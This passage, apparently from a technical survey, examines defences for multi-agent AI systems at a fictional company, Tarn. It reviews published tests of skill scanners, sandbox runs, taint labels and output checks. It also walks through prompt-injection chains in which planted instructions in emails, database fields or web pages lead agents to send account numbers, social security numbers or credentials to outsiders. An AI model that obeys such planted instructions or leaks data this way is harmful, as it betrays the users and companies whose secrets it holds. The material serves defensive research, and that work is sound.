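*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces the SkillFortify scanner and reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills generated for the test. Wang and colleagues found that it flagged 49.9 per cent of 545 harmless skills in the unfamiliar collections. The SkillFortify paper warns that skills from real installations would be a harder test because they often run other programs and use the network.

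A scanner's results also depend on the test settings. In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, Cisco's Skill Scanner, a different product from its MCP scanner, caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that it caught only 2.5 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 1.1 per cent of harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, while Wang and colleagues required an alert of high or critical severity and gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text.

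Counting alerts is not a reliable way to tell malicious skills from harmless ones. In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, YARA, a tool that matches files against a library of patterns, raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

### Review by a language model

An LLM can compare a script with its stated purpose. A formatting tool needs neither credentials nor an outside connection, so a model given both M8's description and its code could detect the mismatch. This check is promising because 115 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied had undocumented functions. But the attacker can also choose a description that fits the code, for example by presenting M8's script as a backup tool.

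Truong-Le and colleagues found that Cisco's Skill Scanner did worse with a small LLM, Qwen3 8B, than without it. With the LLM, the scanner caught 68 malicious skills instead of 73 and flagged 40 harmless ones instead of 33. Part of the difference may come from the decision rule, because they used the scanner's own verdict for the version with the LLM. In their own system, a much larger model made the final judgement. When it had only the skill's contents, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When it also had the findings from static analysis, it flagged only 3 harmless skills but caught only 28 malicious ones.

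*SkillGate* (2026) reports that its detector, which filters text before an LLM judges it, flagged 1.13 per cent of 1,500 harmless skill files, while two static scanners, ClawVet and SkillScanner, flagged 50.4 and 17.4 per cent. Adding an LLM to SkillScanner reduced its false-positive rate to 0.73 per cent, but only at a threshold chosen with hindsight. SkillGate's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the experience with SkillFortify is a reason to wait for tests on other collections.

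LLM review has two further weaknesses. The reviewer reads the attacker's comments in the code, which may contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. The review can also be slow. In Truong-Le and colleagues' system, reviewing the skill's contents alone typically took more than five minutes. That may be acceptable before an installation, but not each time Coder needs a short script. Tarn could reduce the delay by storing the verdict and reusing it while the file is unchanged.

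A verdict also has to stop the script, which the warnings from Triedman and colleagues' coding agents did not do.

### A trial run in isolation

A third method is to run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fake credentials and no access to real data. Monitoring software records which files the code opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. M8's script would read the fake credentials and try to send them out, and the network record would show the destination regardless of how the script was described.

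Liu and colleagues used trial runs to search for malicious skills in public registries. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries and examined them in three stages:

1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, with an LLM's help for the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds and tried several inputs. In 762 cases, they recorded at least one warning sign, such as fake credentials leaving the sandbox.
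3. Two researchers independently reviewed these 762 skills, including their code and the records of the runs. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the original collection.

The registries later removed all 157 skills, which supports the researchers' judgement. There were far fewer independent attackers than skills, however, because one publisher had produced 85 of the skills by imitating well-known brands. Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

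The trial runs may have missed far more malicious skills than they found. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious. In 93.2 per cent of these, they found triggers that had not fired during the run, for instance because the code runs only on a certain date or kind of machine. If that share held for all 4,130 and every such skill were malicious, the study would have confirmed only about 4 per cent of the malicious candidates. Liu and colleagues call these skills potential threats, and only longer or more varied runs could show how many are malicious.

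They also report that, in a separate test, 99.6 per cent of the skills their method flagged were malicious. But the harmless skills in that test came from those without any suspicious pattern, so the test left out the legitimate security tools most likely to cause false alarms.

Trial runs can still make an LLM's review much more accurate. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their large model a record of the trial run along with the skill's contents, it caught 63 of 80 malicious skills instead of 54, and its false alarms fell from 21 to 5. When they added the static findings, it caught 68, still with 5 false alarms. Static findings on their own had made the model too cautious, but they helped when it could compare them with observed behaviour.

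In their sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out each skill but skips dangerous actions and records what it skipped. Software then calculates a score from 0 to 100:

S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + … + eₙ) + b)

Here e₁ is the score for the most serious behaviour, e₂ to eₙ are the scores for the others, and b is a bonus of up to 15 for independent evidence. A highly dangerous action starts at 100 points, but counts for 85 if the skill's files clearly call for it and the sandbox agent skips it. If this happens with the transfer in M8, and the software also finds a minor behaviour worth 40 points, the score is 85 + 4 = 89 before any bonus.

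The software gives little weight to the agent's remark that it refused to send credentials unless the software can trace the request to the skill's files. This rule avoids the mistake a text filter would make with M7, the warning from Records. Truong-Le and colleagues chose the weights by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Even the full system would produce many false alarms on a public registry. If 0.16 per cent of skills are malicious, a registry of 100,000 skills contains 160 malicious ones. At the measured rates, the system would catch 136 of these and flag about 8,300 harmless skills, or about 61 for each malicious one caught. There would be fewer false alarms per malicious skill caught if malicious skills were more common than the confirmed cases suggest.

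### Known packages and signed files

For the fourth check, an owner lists the packages that agents may install and accepts other files only if a trusted publisher has signed them. This requires no judgement about the code. A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. M8's script fails because it came from an email, is not on the list and has no signature that Tarn trusts. The same rule would stop the fake packages in *MalSkillBench* if the list identifies each package exactly, rather than by a familiar-looking name.

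A list of known malicious files lets new code through by default, whereas a list of approved files blocks it. VirusTotal, whose antivirus programs depend heavily on recognising known threats, caught almost none of the newly written code in *MalTool*. Recognising known files is still useful against a campaign that repeats itself. VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of Guo and colleagues' ranking to the top when they tested only skills collected from the wild, 81 per cent of which came from two accounts.

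This strictness is a problem at Tarn, where Coder's job includes writing and running new scripts that wouldn't be on a list made in advance. Tarn could treat these scripts separately, for example by letting them run only in an environment without credentials or outside connections. Hu et al. and Truong-Le et al. tested detectors, not lists of approved files, so their results don't show how much legitimate work such a list would block.

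Approval also doesn't prove that a file is harmless. A trusted publisher can make a mistake or lose control of its signing key, and an approved file-transfer program can still be used to send credentials. But a signature can expose small changes. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations that differed by only three added lines out of 487, which told the agent to run a "backup script" that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A person could easily overlook those lines, but the copy would not match the original publisher's signature.

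An agent could alter an approved file before it runs, so the check has to remain valid until then. Truong-Le and colleagues cite making skill files read-only for the agent as one remedy. Checking the signature again immediately before each run would also reveal a change.

### When a backup is a theft

Suppose Tarn's clerk orders a nightly backup. The backup script reads company files, including the credentials file, and sends them to a storage company. In a static scan or a trial run, it looks much like M8's script. The differences are that the clerk ordered the backup and Tarn chose the storage company.

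Legitimate security tools cause many of the false alarms. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a static scan of the instruction files of 138,133 skills, which flagged 1.75 per cent of them. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners. Raising the threshold would therefore remove many lower-scoring skills but still flag these tools.

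Tarn could instead write a rule that includes the missing facts:

¬(reads_credentials ∧ outside_connection ∧ ¬(backup_ordered ∧ approved_address))

This rule forbids a script from both reading credentials and opening an outside connection unless the clerk has ordered a backup and the data goes to an approved address. A trial run can show what the script does and where it sends the data. As with the refund rule, confirmation of the order has to come from the clerk.

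Both conditions in the exception are necessary. Without the check on the address, M8's script could pass on any night when the clerk had ordered a backup. Without the check on the order, an attacker could get Tarn's credentials copied to the storage company at any time, which may be harmful even if the attacker can't read the copy. The order should also identify the exact script. Tarn should enforce the address during the real run too, because a script can contact one server in a trial and another later.

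A public registry can't apply this rule because it has no record of what each user has ordered or which addresses each user trusts. It can remove skills that have no legitimate use, but for a backup program or a security scanner, the system where the code will run has to make the final decision.

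## Checking responses for protected data

The request for the bank list (M3) is one plausible sentence, but the reply (M4) contains 240 account numbers, which software can find and count. Checking replies can therefore stop a theft that a check on requests missed. It can also catch an agent that shares too much when answering a harmless question, which a check on requests would rightly allow.

### How an honest reply becomes suspicious

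Records is an honest agent, and M4 is an accurate answer to a colleague. An inspector marks M4 only because Orchestrator is not allowed to have account numbers for an email reply. To decide this, the inspector has to list the data items in the message, identify the recipient and establish the purpose.

Simple checks look only at the contents of a reply. They need no information about its recipient or purpose, but without it they can't distinguish a theft from the refund run.

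### Known formats and planted decoys

Many secrets have a recognisable form. Payment card numbers contain a check digit, and Tarn's account numbers have four digits, a hyphen and four more digits. A search for such patterns is fast and needs no language model, but it can mistake one kind of number for another. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a ticket number that looked like a US social security number.

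A defender can detect copied data by planting a decoy, often called a canary. This is an invented item that no legitimate task uses, such as a fake password in a credentials file. The item is unique, so if it appears in an outgoing message, someone or something has copied it from that file.

Whether a decoy proves a leak depends on where it appears. If Tarn added an invented customer to its database, that customer would appear in a legitimate reply to Orchestrator, because the refund run covers every customer. The same entry in an email to an outsider would prove a leak. The absence of a decoy proves little, because a thief who takes only some of the entries can miss it. If a thief took 24 random entries from a list of 241 that included one decoy, the chance of taking the decoy would be only 10 per cent. With ten decoys among 250 entries, the chance of taking at least one would be 64 per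 cent.

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of agent activity, about half of which contained leaks.

| Method | Leaks caught | Harmless pieces wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Decoys and known formats | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The last row is odd, because adding methods should not remove false alarms if any one method can mark a message. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8 per cent for the language model alone, so the apparent improvement may not be real. The gap between 18 and 93 per cent is far too large for this inconsistency to explain.

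Format checks and decoys missed so much because the agents usually reworded what they leaked. In a breakdown of 226 leaks, 184 were reworded, such as a remark that a patient was being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnosis code. It is unclear why the breakdown is so small, since the experiment found leaks in about 3,400 runs. A leaked medical fact does harm in any wording, but a thief needs the exact digits of an account number, so a format check is more useful at Tarn than in a hospital.

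### Levels and clearance

A more informed check also considers the recipient. Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSafe*, give each piece of information a security level and each agent a clearance. Information at level i may reach agent v only if

ℓ(v) ≥ i

where ℓ(v) is the agent's clearance. Tarn could put order statuses at level 1, names at level 2 and account numbers at level 3. If Mailer has clearance 2 and outsiders have clearance 0, the rule stops both M5 and M6. It doesn't stop M4. Orchestrator needs clearance 3 for the refund run, and it has the same clearance in the middle of the month.

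AgentSafe has two main parts. ThreatSieve verifies the sender's identity and lets a message through only if the sender's clearance is at least as high as the recipient's. HierarCache sorts an agent's memory into layers by security level and puts irrelevant or harmful material in a "junk" layer, which a language model reviews periodically. A message enters a layer only if the sender's clearance is at least as high as the message's level and the content passes a further check.

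Neither of these conditions compares the message's level with the recipient's clearance. An agent with clearance 3 could send level 3 data to an agent with clearance 1 and satisfy both. Anyone building such a system therefore has to enforce the main rule separately. The condition on senders is also very restrictive. If Intake had a lower clearance than Orchestrator, ThreatSieve would stop M2, but also every ordinary email summary.

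Mao and colleagues tested AgentSafe with six agents and an attacker over as many as 50 turns of conversation. On one of their two datasets, it stopped 81 per cent of attempts to extract information through the links between agents at turn 5, and 55 per cent at turn 50. Without AgentSafe, the figures were 34 and 28 per cent. Against attackers who manipulated identities, its success rate fell from 77 to 46 per cent. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80 per cent, which is true of some attacks but not of these. The measure doesn't show how much legitimate work the system would block, because it counts only attacks stopped.

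### What the purpose allows

The fourth check is whether the task needs the data. In a typical scenario from El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, AgentLeak, the task needs three of the 29 sensitive fields. Two specialists, such as a compliance officer in the healthcare scenarios, rated how necessary each field was, and a field counted as allowed only if both considered it at least probably required. Their agreement was substantial (0.75 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). People can therefore specify what a task needs fairly consistently, but someone has to do this for every kind of task.

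A language model then scores how closely a message matches each disallowed field in meaning. The threshold for a leak was 0.72. In a calibration test on 200 pieces of agent activity, a threshold of 0.60 caught 97 per cent of leaks and wrongly marked 12 per cent of harmless pieces as leaks. A threshold of 0.85 caught 79 per cent of leaks and wrongly marked 1 per cent of harmless pieces.

If only one message in 1,000 leaked data, the combined method would have a precision of about 2 per cent, as low as that of the checks on requests. But agents over-share much more often than outsiders attack them. If one message in ten leaked data, precision would be about 68 per cent. An owner who wants to reduce over-sharing could handle that many false alarms, especially if software removes the surplus fields without involving a person.

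### Four replies under four checks

The table below applies all four checks to replies at Tarn. In this example, Tarn has planted an invented customer in its database and a fake password in its credentials file. In the third row, the clerk asks for a summary of yesterday's errors, and Coder's reply to Orchestrator includes the real password for the mail server.

| Reply | Known format | Decoy | Clearance | Purpose |
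|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request answered with data (M4) | Marks the account numbers | Marks the invented customer | Passes it, because Orchestrator has clearance for account numbers | Marks it, because an email reply doesn't need them |
| Malicious request refused (M7) | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Innocent request answered with too much data (the error summary) | Marks it if the password has a recognisable form | Passes it, because the real password is not a decoy | Marks it if the password still has its level attached and Orchestrator lacks that clearance | Marks it, because an error summary doesn't need a password |
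| Authorised disclosure (the refund run) | Wrongly marks it | Wrongly marks it | Passes it | Passes it |

M7 does well here because these checks look for protected data, not hostile language. A refusal can still leak protected data. For example, if Records replied that it could not discuss Bellweather Café's unpaid bill, it would reveal that the café has one.

Only the purpose check handles all four replies correctly, provided the purpose comes from the clerk's orders and not from the request. It is also the slowest and takes the most work to set up. Tarn could run the format check first and the purpose check only on replies that contain account numbers or passwords. This would save time but miss protected data that has been reworded.

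### Passwords in an old log

The error summary resembles a leak that *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested on OpenClaw and two related platforms. These agents run continuously on the user's system, with lasting access to files and credentials. The software between the model and its tools logs every tool call, including the full text of what the agent sent, so any password in a call is also stored in the log in plain text.

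The leak happens later, when the user makes a routine request that leads the agent to read the log, and the old password appears in the new output. A check on requests would miss this leak because the request contains nothing malicious. The agent that reads the log may also have had no part in the task that put the password there.

The researchers planted unique credentials in a fresh copy of each platform, gave the agent its task, and used software to search nine output channels for the credentials, including the reply, outgoing messages, memory and the log. They scored each task from 0 (fully compromised) to 1 (fully secure), giving more weight to more dangerous credentials. On SeClaw, the platform with the most defences, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on the log tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. Security on the same platform can therefore depend heavily on the model, which is a good reason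 to check the output rather than rely on the model to withhold credentials.

An agent may also hide only some of the protected data, such as an API key (a password for a program), and still reveal the database password. A check should therefore examine the whole reply even if the agent has already hidden part of it.

Added defences sometimes moved a leak instead of stopping it. On OpenClaw, an agent that had to send a notification could decide in free text whether to include a credential. SeClaw replaced this with a form that had a field for the message body, and some agents put the credential in that field. Across all 146 tasks on data crossing a boundary, SeClaw cut the attack success rate from 68 to 14 per cent for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose from 45 to 50 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A check on replies has to cover what agents enter in such forms as well as what they write to people.

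The simplest remedy is to keep passwords out of the log. Tarn's log could record that Mailer used the mail password without recording the password itself. The same applies to the inspector, which reads every reply and could copy the protected data into its own log. An alert about M4 should give the number of account numbers, 240, without listing them.

### From a public table to an outside email

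In the log case, nobody has to plan the leak. Naik and colleagues studied a deliberate theft, which they call OMNI-LEAK, in a system much like Tarn. An orchestrator gives work to a data agent, which turns questions into database queries, and to a messenger agent, which sends email. The database has a public table about employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The data agent can read the private table only when the person using the system has permission. An attacker without permission can't get the numbers by asking, however cleverly, so the attack has to wait for someone who has it:

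1. The attacker puts an instruction in the public table, in a text field meant for department names.
2. A user with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The data agent reads the instruction and retrieves the social security numbers from the private table.
4. Its reply gives the orchestrator the numbers and tells it to email them to an outside address.
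5. The orchestrator passes them to the messenger agent, which sends the email.

The access control works as designed, because the user has permission. A clearance check would pass the reply in step 4 for the same reason and would first flag the email in step 5. A purpose check could stop the theft in step 4, because finding out where Mark works doesn't require a social security number.

The researchers tested five models with ten attacks, five harmless questions and databases of three sizes. Each attack had two versions, one for an attacker who knew the database's layout and one for an attacker who didn't. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model, and reported the average number of user questions per leak. The ranges below cover the three database sizes, with the corresponding leak rates in brackets.

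| Model | Attacker has the layout | Attacker lacks the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 questions (17–25%) | 7–9 questions (11–14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 questions (6–11%) | 14–20 questions (5–7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 questions (4–6%) | 34–56 questions (2–3%) |
| o4-mini | 500 questions in the smallest database (0.2%), no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

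The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers rounded up the number of questions. Hiding the layout helped a little, and the size of the database made no consistent difference. Even the lowest rate matters in regular use. If 100 employees each asked one question a day and 1 question in 500 caused a leak, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak within five days.

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 runs, so its true leak rate against these attacks is probably below 0.1 per cent. It was less resistant to a variant with no messenger agent, where the instruction was to copy the private data into the public table. With the smallest database, this worked for about one in 78 questions. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training against phishing made it avoid strange email addresses but not the copying. This variant involves no email, so a check on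 outgoing mail would miss it.

Using a model more resistant to leaks as the orchestrator did not prevent them when a less resistant model ran the data agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, a leak took only 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, as Intake does in M2, so Claude no longer had the suspicious wording. When the roles were reversed, four of the six settings had no leaks and the other two had very few.

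The paraphrase hid the attacker's intention but not the numbers. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the exact numbers reached the attacker's address, so searching outgoing mail for the numbers' format would have found every leak they counted. They did not test this check. They recommend monitoring before and after every exchange between agents and alerting a person immediately.

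### Leaks that the final answer hides

Many privacy tests examine only the final answer to the user. To measure what this misses, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models. They ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows how often the two-agent version leaked at least one disallowed field.

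| Model | Final answer | Messages between agents | Clean answer but a leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Protected data leaked through shared memory in 46.7 per cent of runs, and all of those runs also leaked data in a message or the final answer. Across all three channels, 68.9 per cent of the two-agent runs leaked something, compared with 43.2 per cent of the single-agent runs. The two-agent systems included less protected data in their answers to the user but spread more of it internally.

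A check on the final answer misses a leak in 41.7 per cent of all runs, although the paper describes this figure as the share of violations missed. Such a check misses about 61 per cent of the runs with a leak. A perfect check on the messages between agents would have found a leak in almost all the runs that had one.

Attacks made little difference to how often messages between agents leaked protected data. Leaks occurred in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack, 70.6 per cent with a weak attacker and 66.3 per cent with a strong one. Most happened because agents gave other agents more context than the task required. The paper reports lower rates, 28 to 35 per cent, in separate attack-free tests of four agent frameworks. It attributes the difference to attacks, but the rates above do not support this explanation.

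The models are old and the definition of a leak is strict, so the results are better evidence of where to look for leaks than of how often current systems leak. A specialist who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks agreed with 94.

In a separate set of attack-free scenarios, an ordinary filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48 to 1 per cent, but leaks inside the system stayed at 31 per cent. Instructions to protect privacy cut leaks in the final answer to 19 per cent, but internal leaks only to 29 per cent.

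The researchers built an interceptor that masks disallowed fields in messages and memory before they reach the next agent. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, and task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. At Tarn, the interceptor would turn M4 into a list of names without account numbers. In a separate test, completion fell to between 35 and 65 per cent when the researchers stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, so masking only what the task doesn't need is the better design.

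### Why outgoing traffic needs its own check

An agent can also send secrets directly to an attacker while its final answer is harmless. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web address a user mentions. The user asked for a summary of a page whose title, description, text or links contained a hidden instruction to make a web request that included a secret from the agent's working text.

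The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (about 88 per cent, though 89 per cent in the paper's summary). In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the user received a normal answer with no sign of the theft, so checking that answer would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

These conditions favoured the attacker because the agent used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with almost no safety instructions, and the researchers put the secrets directly into its working text. A better-protected agent would probably leak less often. But a check of only the answer to the user would still miss the remaining leaks, because the data leaves through a tool call.

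Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs of each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leak rate from 100 to 67 per cent. Putting labels around the untrusted text made no difference. A list of approved web addresses stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. Software enforces the list when the agent makes the request, so the list works even after the model has accepted the attacker's instruction.

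A filter for words such as "password" and "token" in web addresses also had a perfect record, but this result is harder to interpret because the researchers recorded an attempt in only 7 of the 30 runs with the filter, compared with all 30 without it. The filter acts after the agent has chosen what to do, so it can't explain why the agent tried less often.

The attacker's server in these tests was obviously not on the approved list. A real attacker might use a compromised but legitimate site, or an approved site that redirects elsewhere. Sensitive data can also be spread over several messages that each look harmless.

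An address list would suit Coder, which seldom needs to contact anyone, but not Mailer, which has to write to new customers. For Mailer, Tarn could check the destination and contents together, allowing order statuses to go to any customer but account numbers only to the bank that pays the refunds. M6 would break this rule on any day of the month, whatever reason Orchestrator gave for sending the list.

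Routes other than messages need checks too. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents put unnecessary sensitive data into tool calls in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, and that system logs leaked even more often. Checking messages alone cannot show that no private information has leaked. At Tarn, for example, M8's script could send out the company's files without any agent writing another message.

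## Following a cascade through the network of agents

The theft at Tarn takes six messages, but a check on one message can only produce an alert about that message. An alert on M1 is about a strange email, and an alert on M6 is about account numbers leaving the company. The owner needs to know whether the two alerts belong to the same attack and, if so, which other messages and agents were involved.

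### From separate alerts to one path

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, trace attacks with a graph that has one node for each agent in each round of work. One type of edge joins an agent to itself in the next round, because the agent keeps its memory. The other joins a sender to a recipient, but only if the recipient used the message in its next step. In this form, the theft at Tarn is the path

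outsider → Intake₁ → Orchestrator₂ → Records₃ → Orchestrator₄ → Mailer₅ → outsider

The small numbers are rounds, and the six arrows are M1 to M6. Orchestrator appears twice because it acts twice. If each agent had only one node, M3 and M4 would form a loop between Orchestrator and Records, and the diagram would no longer show the order of events.

To combine alerts, software starts at a marked message and follows the edges backwards. From M6 it reaches M5, M4, M3, M2 and M1. If an inspector has also marked M1 and M3, all three alerts lie on one path and become one finding that starts with the outsider's email. The unmarked messages on the path, M2, M4 and M5, are then also worth checking more closely.

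An edge requires the recipient to have used the message. Almost everything at Tarn passes through Orchestrator, so if an edge only meant that one message came before another, software could connect nearly any two alerts from the same day. But it is hard to establish which messages an LLM used, because it processes everything in its context together.

### Several chances to catch one chain

A longer chain gives an inspector more chances. If it catches each harmful message with probability r, and its misses are independent, it catches at least one of k messages with probability

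1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

because the chain escapes only if the inspector misses all k messages. An inspector with a recall of only 0.4 would catch 78 per cent of three-message chains and 95 per cent of six-message chains. False alarms accumulate in the same way.

Similar inspectors fall short of this because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 30 per cent of chains are so mildly worded that the inspector misses every message in them, and that it catches 57 per cent of the messages in the other chains. Its average recall is still 0.4, but six checks now catch only about 70 per cent of chains. More checks of the same kind can't raise this figure, because they would also miss the other 30 per cent.

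For the same reason, a second inspector helps most if it relies on different evidence, such as where a message came from instead of how it is worded.

### Taint labels

A taint label is a tag that software attaches to untrusted or secret data and copies to everything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to computer security research from 1976. Tarn could use two labels, U for untrusted and S for secret, in three steps:

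1. Label data when it enters. Software gives U to text from outsiders and S to data from the customer database or the credentials file. The clerk's orders get neither.
2. Copy the labels. When an agent writes a message, saves a file or calls a tool, software gives the result every label in the agent's context.
3. Check actions that send data out. If such an action carries both U and S, software holds it and raises an alarm.

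The second step is a simple union. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, and an agent has read x₁ to xₙ, then

L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces a system called FIDES, which builds this rule into the loop that runs an agent. The loop adds the labels of each new message to those of the conversation so far and gives the combined labels to the next tool call. The table below applies the procedure to the theft at Tarn.

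| Message | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M1, outsider to Intake | U | The email comes from outside |
| M2, Intake to Orchestrator | U | Intake wrote it after reading M1 |
| M3, Orchestrator to Records | U | Orchestrator wrote it after reading M2 |
| M4, Records to Orchestrator | U and S | Records answered M3 with customer data |
| M5, Orchestrator to Mailer | U and S | It contains the list from M4 |
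| M6, Mailer to outsider | U and S: alarm | Mailer is about to send the list out |

Software copies the label whatever the text says, so the label survives Intake's rewording in M2, unlike the markers in Wang and Zhang's experiments. If each U also records which email it came from, an investigator can trace the alarm on M6 directly to M1.

M7, the warning from Records, carries U because it quotes the attacker's request, but it has no S and stays inside the company, so it passes. M8 is harder because the script copies files without going through a model, and labels on messages don't follow the data. The operating system would have to label the running script and the files it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that software can track labels at many levels, from single processor instructions to whole computers, and that the level determines what the tracking can guarantee.

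The alarm rule also misses leaks that involve no outsider's text. If an agent carelessly includes account numbers in a newsletter, the newsletter carries S but not U. A second rule in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* covers this case by allowing a tool call to send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This requires S to list the permitted readers. The list would also prevent a false alarm when an agent answers a customer's email about an order, since the reply combines an outsider's text with S data but the customer is allowed to read that data.

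*SafeFlow* (2026) applies taint labels to a whole multi-agent workflow. In its example, someone asks the agents to read a configuration file and email a token (a credential that works like a password) from it to an outside address. The label stays attached while one step retrieves the file, another rewrites the text and a third prepares the email. SafeFlow holds irreversible actions until it has checked the complete path, and blocks this email.

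SafeFlow still uses LLMs for some steps, including the first labelling of the request and the reconstruction of what happened across messages and tool records. The labelling model must choose from a fixed set of labels and cite the text that supports each choice. This limits its errors but does not eliminate them, and the workflow would pass on a wrong initial label just as it would a correct one.

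### When everything carries a label

Suppose the clerk orders the refund run after Orchestrator has handled the day's email, so Orchestrator's context already carries U. Orchestrator asks Records for the customer list, which adds S, and tells Mailer to send the refunds to the bank. The message to Mailer carries both labels and sets off the alarm, although no email influenced the refunds.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes the rule of copying labels from an LLM's context to its output as sound but possibly too conservative. The rule is sound because the output receives the labels of everything that could have influenced it. Since an LLM combines everything in its context, this includes material that made no difference to the answer, a problem called over-tainting.

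Labels accumulate quickly. If each step of a job has a 20 per cent chance of bringing in untrusted text, the chance that the agent's context is still free of U after ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If secret data arrives independently at the same rate, about 80 per cent of agents carry both labels after ten steps, so an alarm triggered by that combination would sound too often to be useful. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise reports that the loss of useful work grows with the number of tool calls a task needs.

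*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. In 140 cases where no untrusted information reached a sensitive action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where several sources covered the same topic, while FIDES did so in nine.

The comparison also included 40 cases of implicit flow, in which untrusted text affects a decision without being copied into the result. For example, an email might determine which of two files an agent sends. NeuroTaint caught 37 of these cases and FIDES caught 17. A tracker can therefore raise too many alarms in one setting and miss real flows in another. NeuroTaint's developers designed the comparison, so independent tests might show a smaller gap.

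### The price of narrower labels

One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the agent that makes the plans. In the dual-LLM pattern, which FIDES uses, the planning model handles an email as a variable whose contents it never reads. If the plan needs something from the email, a second, quarantined model reads it in isolation. At Tarn, Orchestrator could have the quarantined model extract an order number and keep its own context free of U. The method assumes the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It also makes it harder for an agent to follow legitimate instructions from outside, such as the documentation of a program it has to use.

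*ORBIT* measured how much this isolation reduces task completion. In its version, a quarantined model summarises what tools return before the working agents read it. When several agents repaired software together, they resolved 9.2 percentage points fewer issues with this defence than without it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0), and the loss occurred whether or not there was an attack. The defence reduced a compromised agent's success rate from 72 to 48 per cent. ORBIT tested isolation, not label tracking, so the 9.2 points do not estimate the loss under a full system such as FIDES. AGATE, which judges actions partly by the origin of their data, also blocked some harmless work.

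*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes another approach, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer is about as useful as the original and needs only those messages' labels. On refund day, Orchestrator's instruction to Mailer would come from only the clerk's order and the customer list, so it would lose its U label. The method takes extra computation for each answer.

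*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each source, instead of just yes or no. An owner would then have to decide how much to allow. The paper also discusses letting a person approve doubtful actions, and plans that take labels into account to reduce the number of approvals needed. A valid signature from a known author could justify a more lenient label.

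*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* finds that giving sensitive tools to only a few agents can reduce the loss of useful work. Tarn already does this in part, since only Records reads the database. But Orchestrator receives both the email tasks and the customer list, so their labels combine there. A separate orchestrator for refund runs, with no access to email, would avoid the false alarm on refund day.

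### Attacking and infected agents

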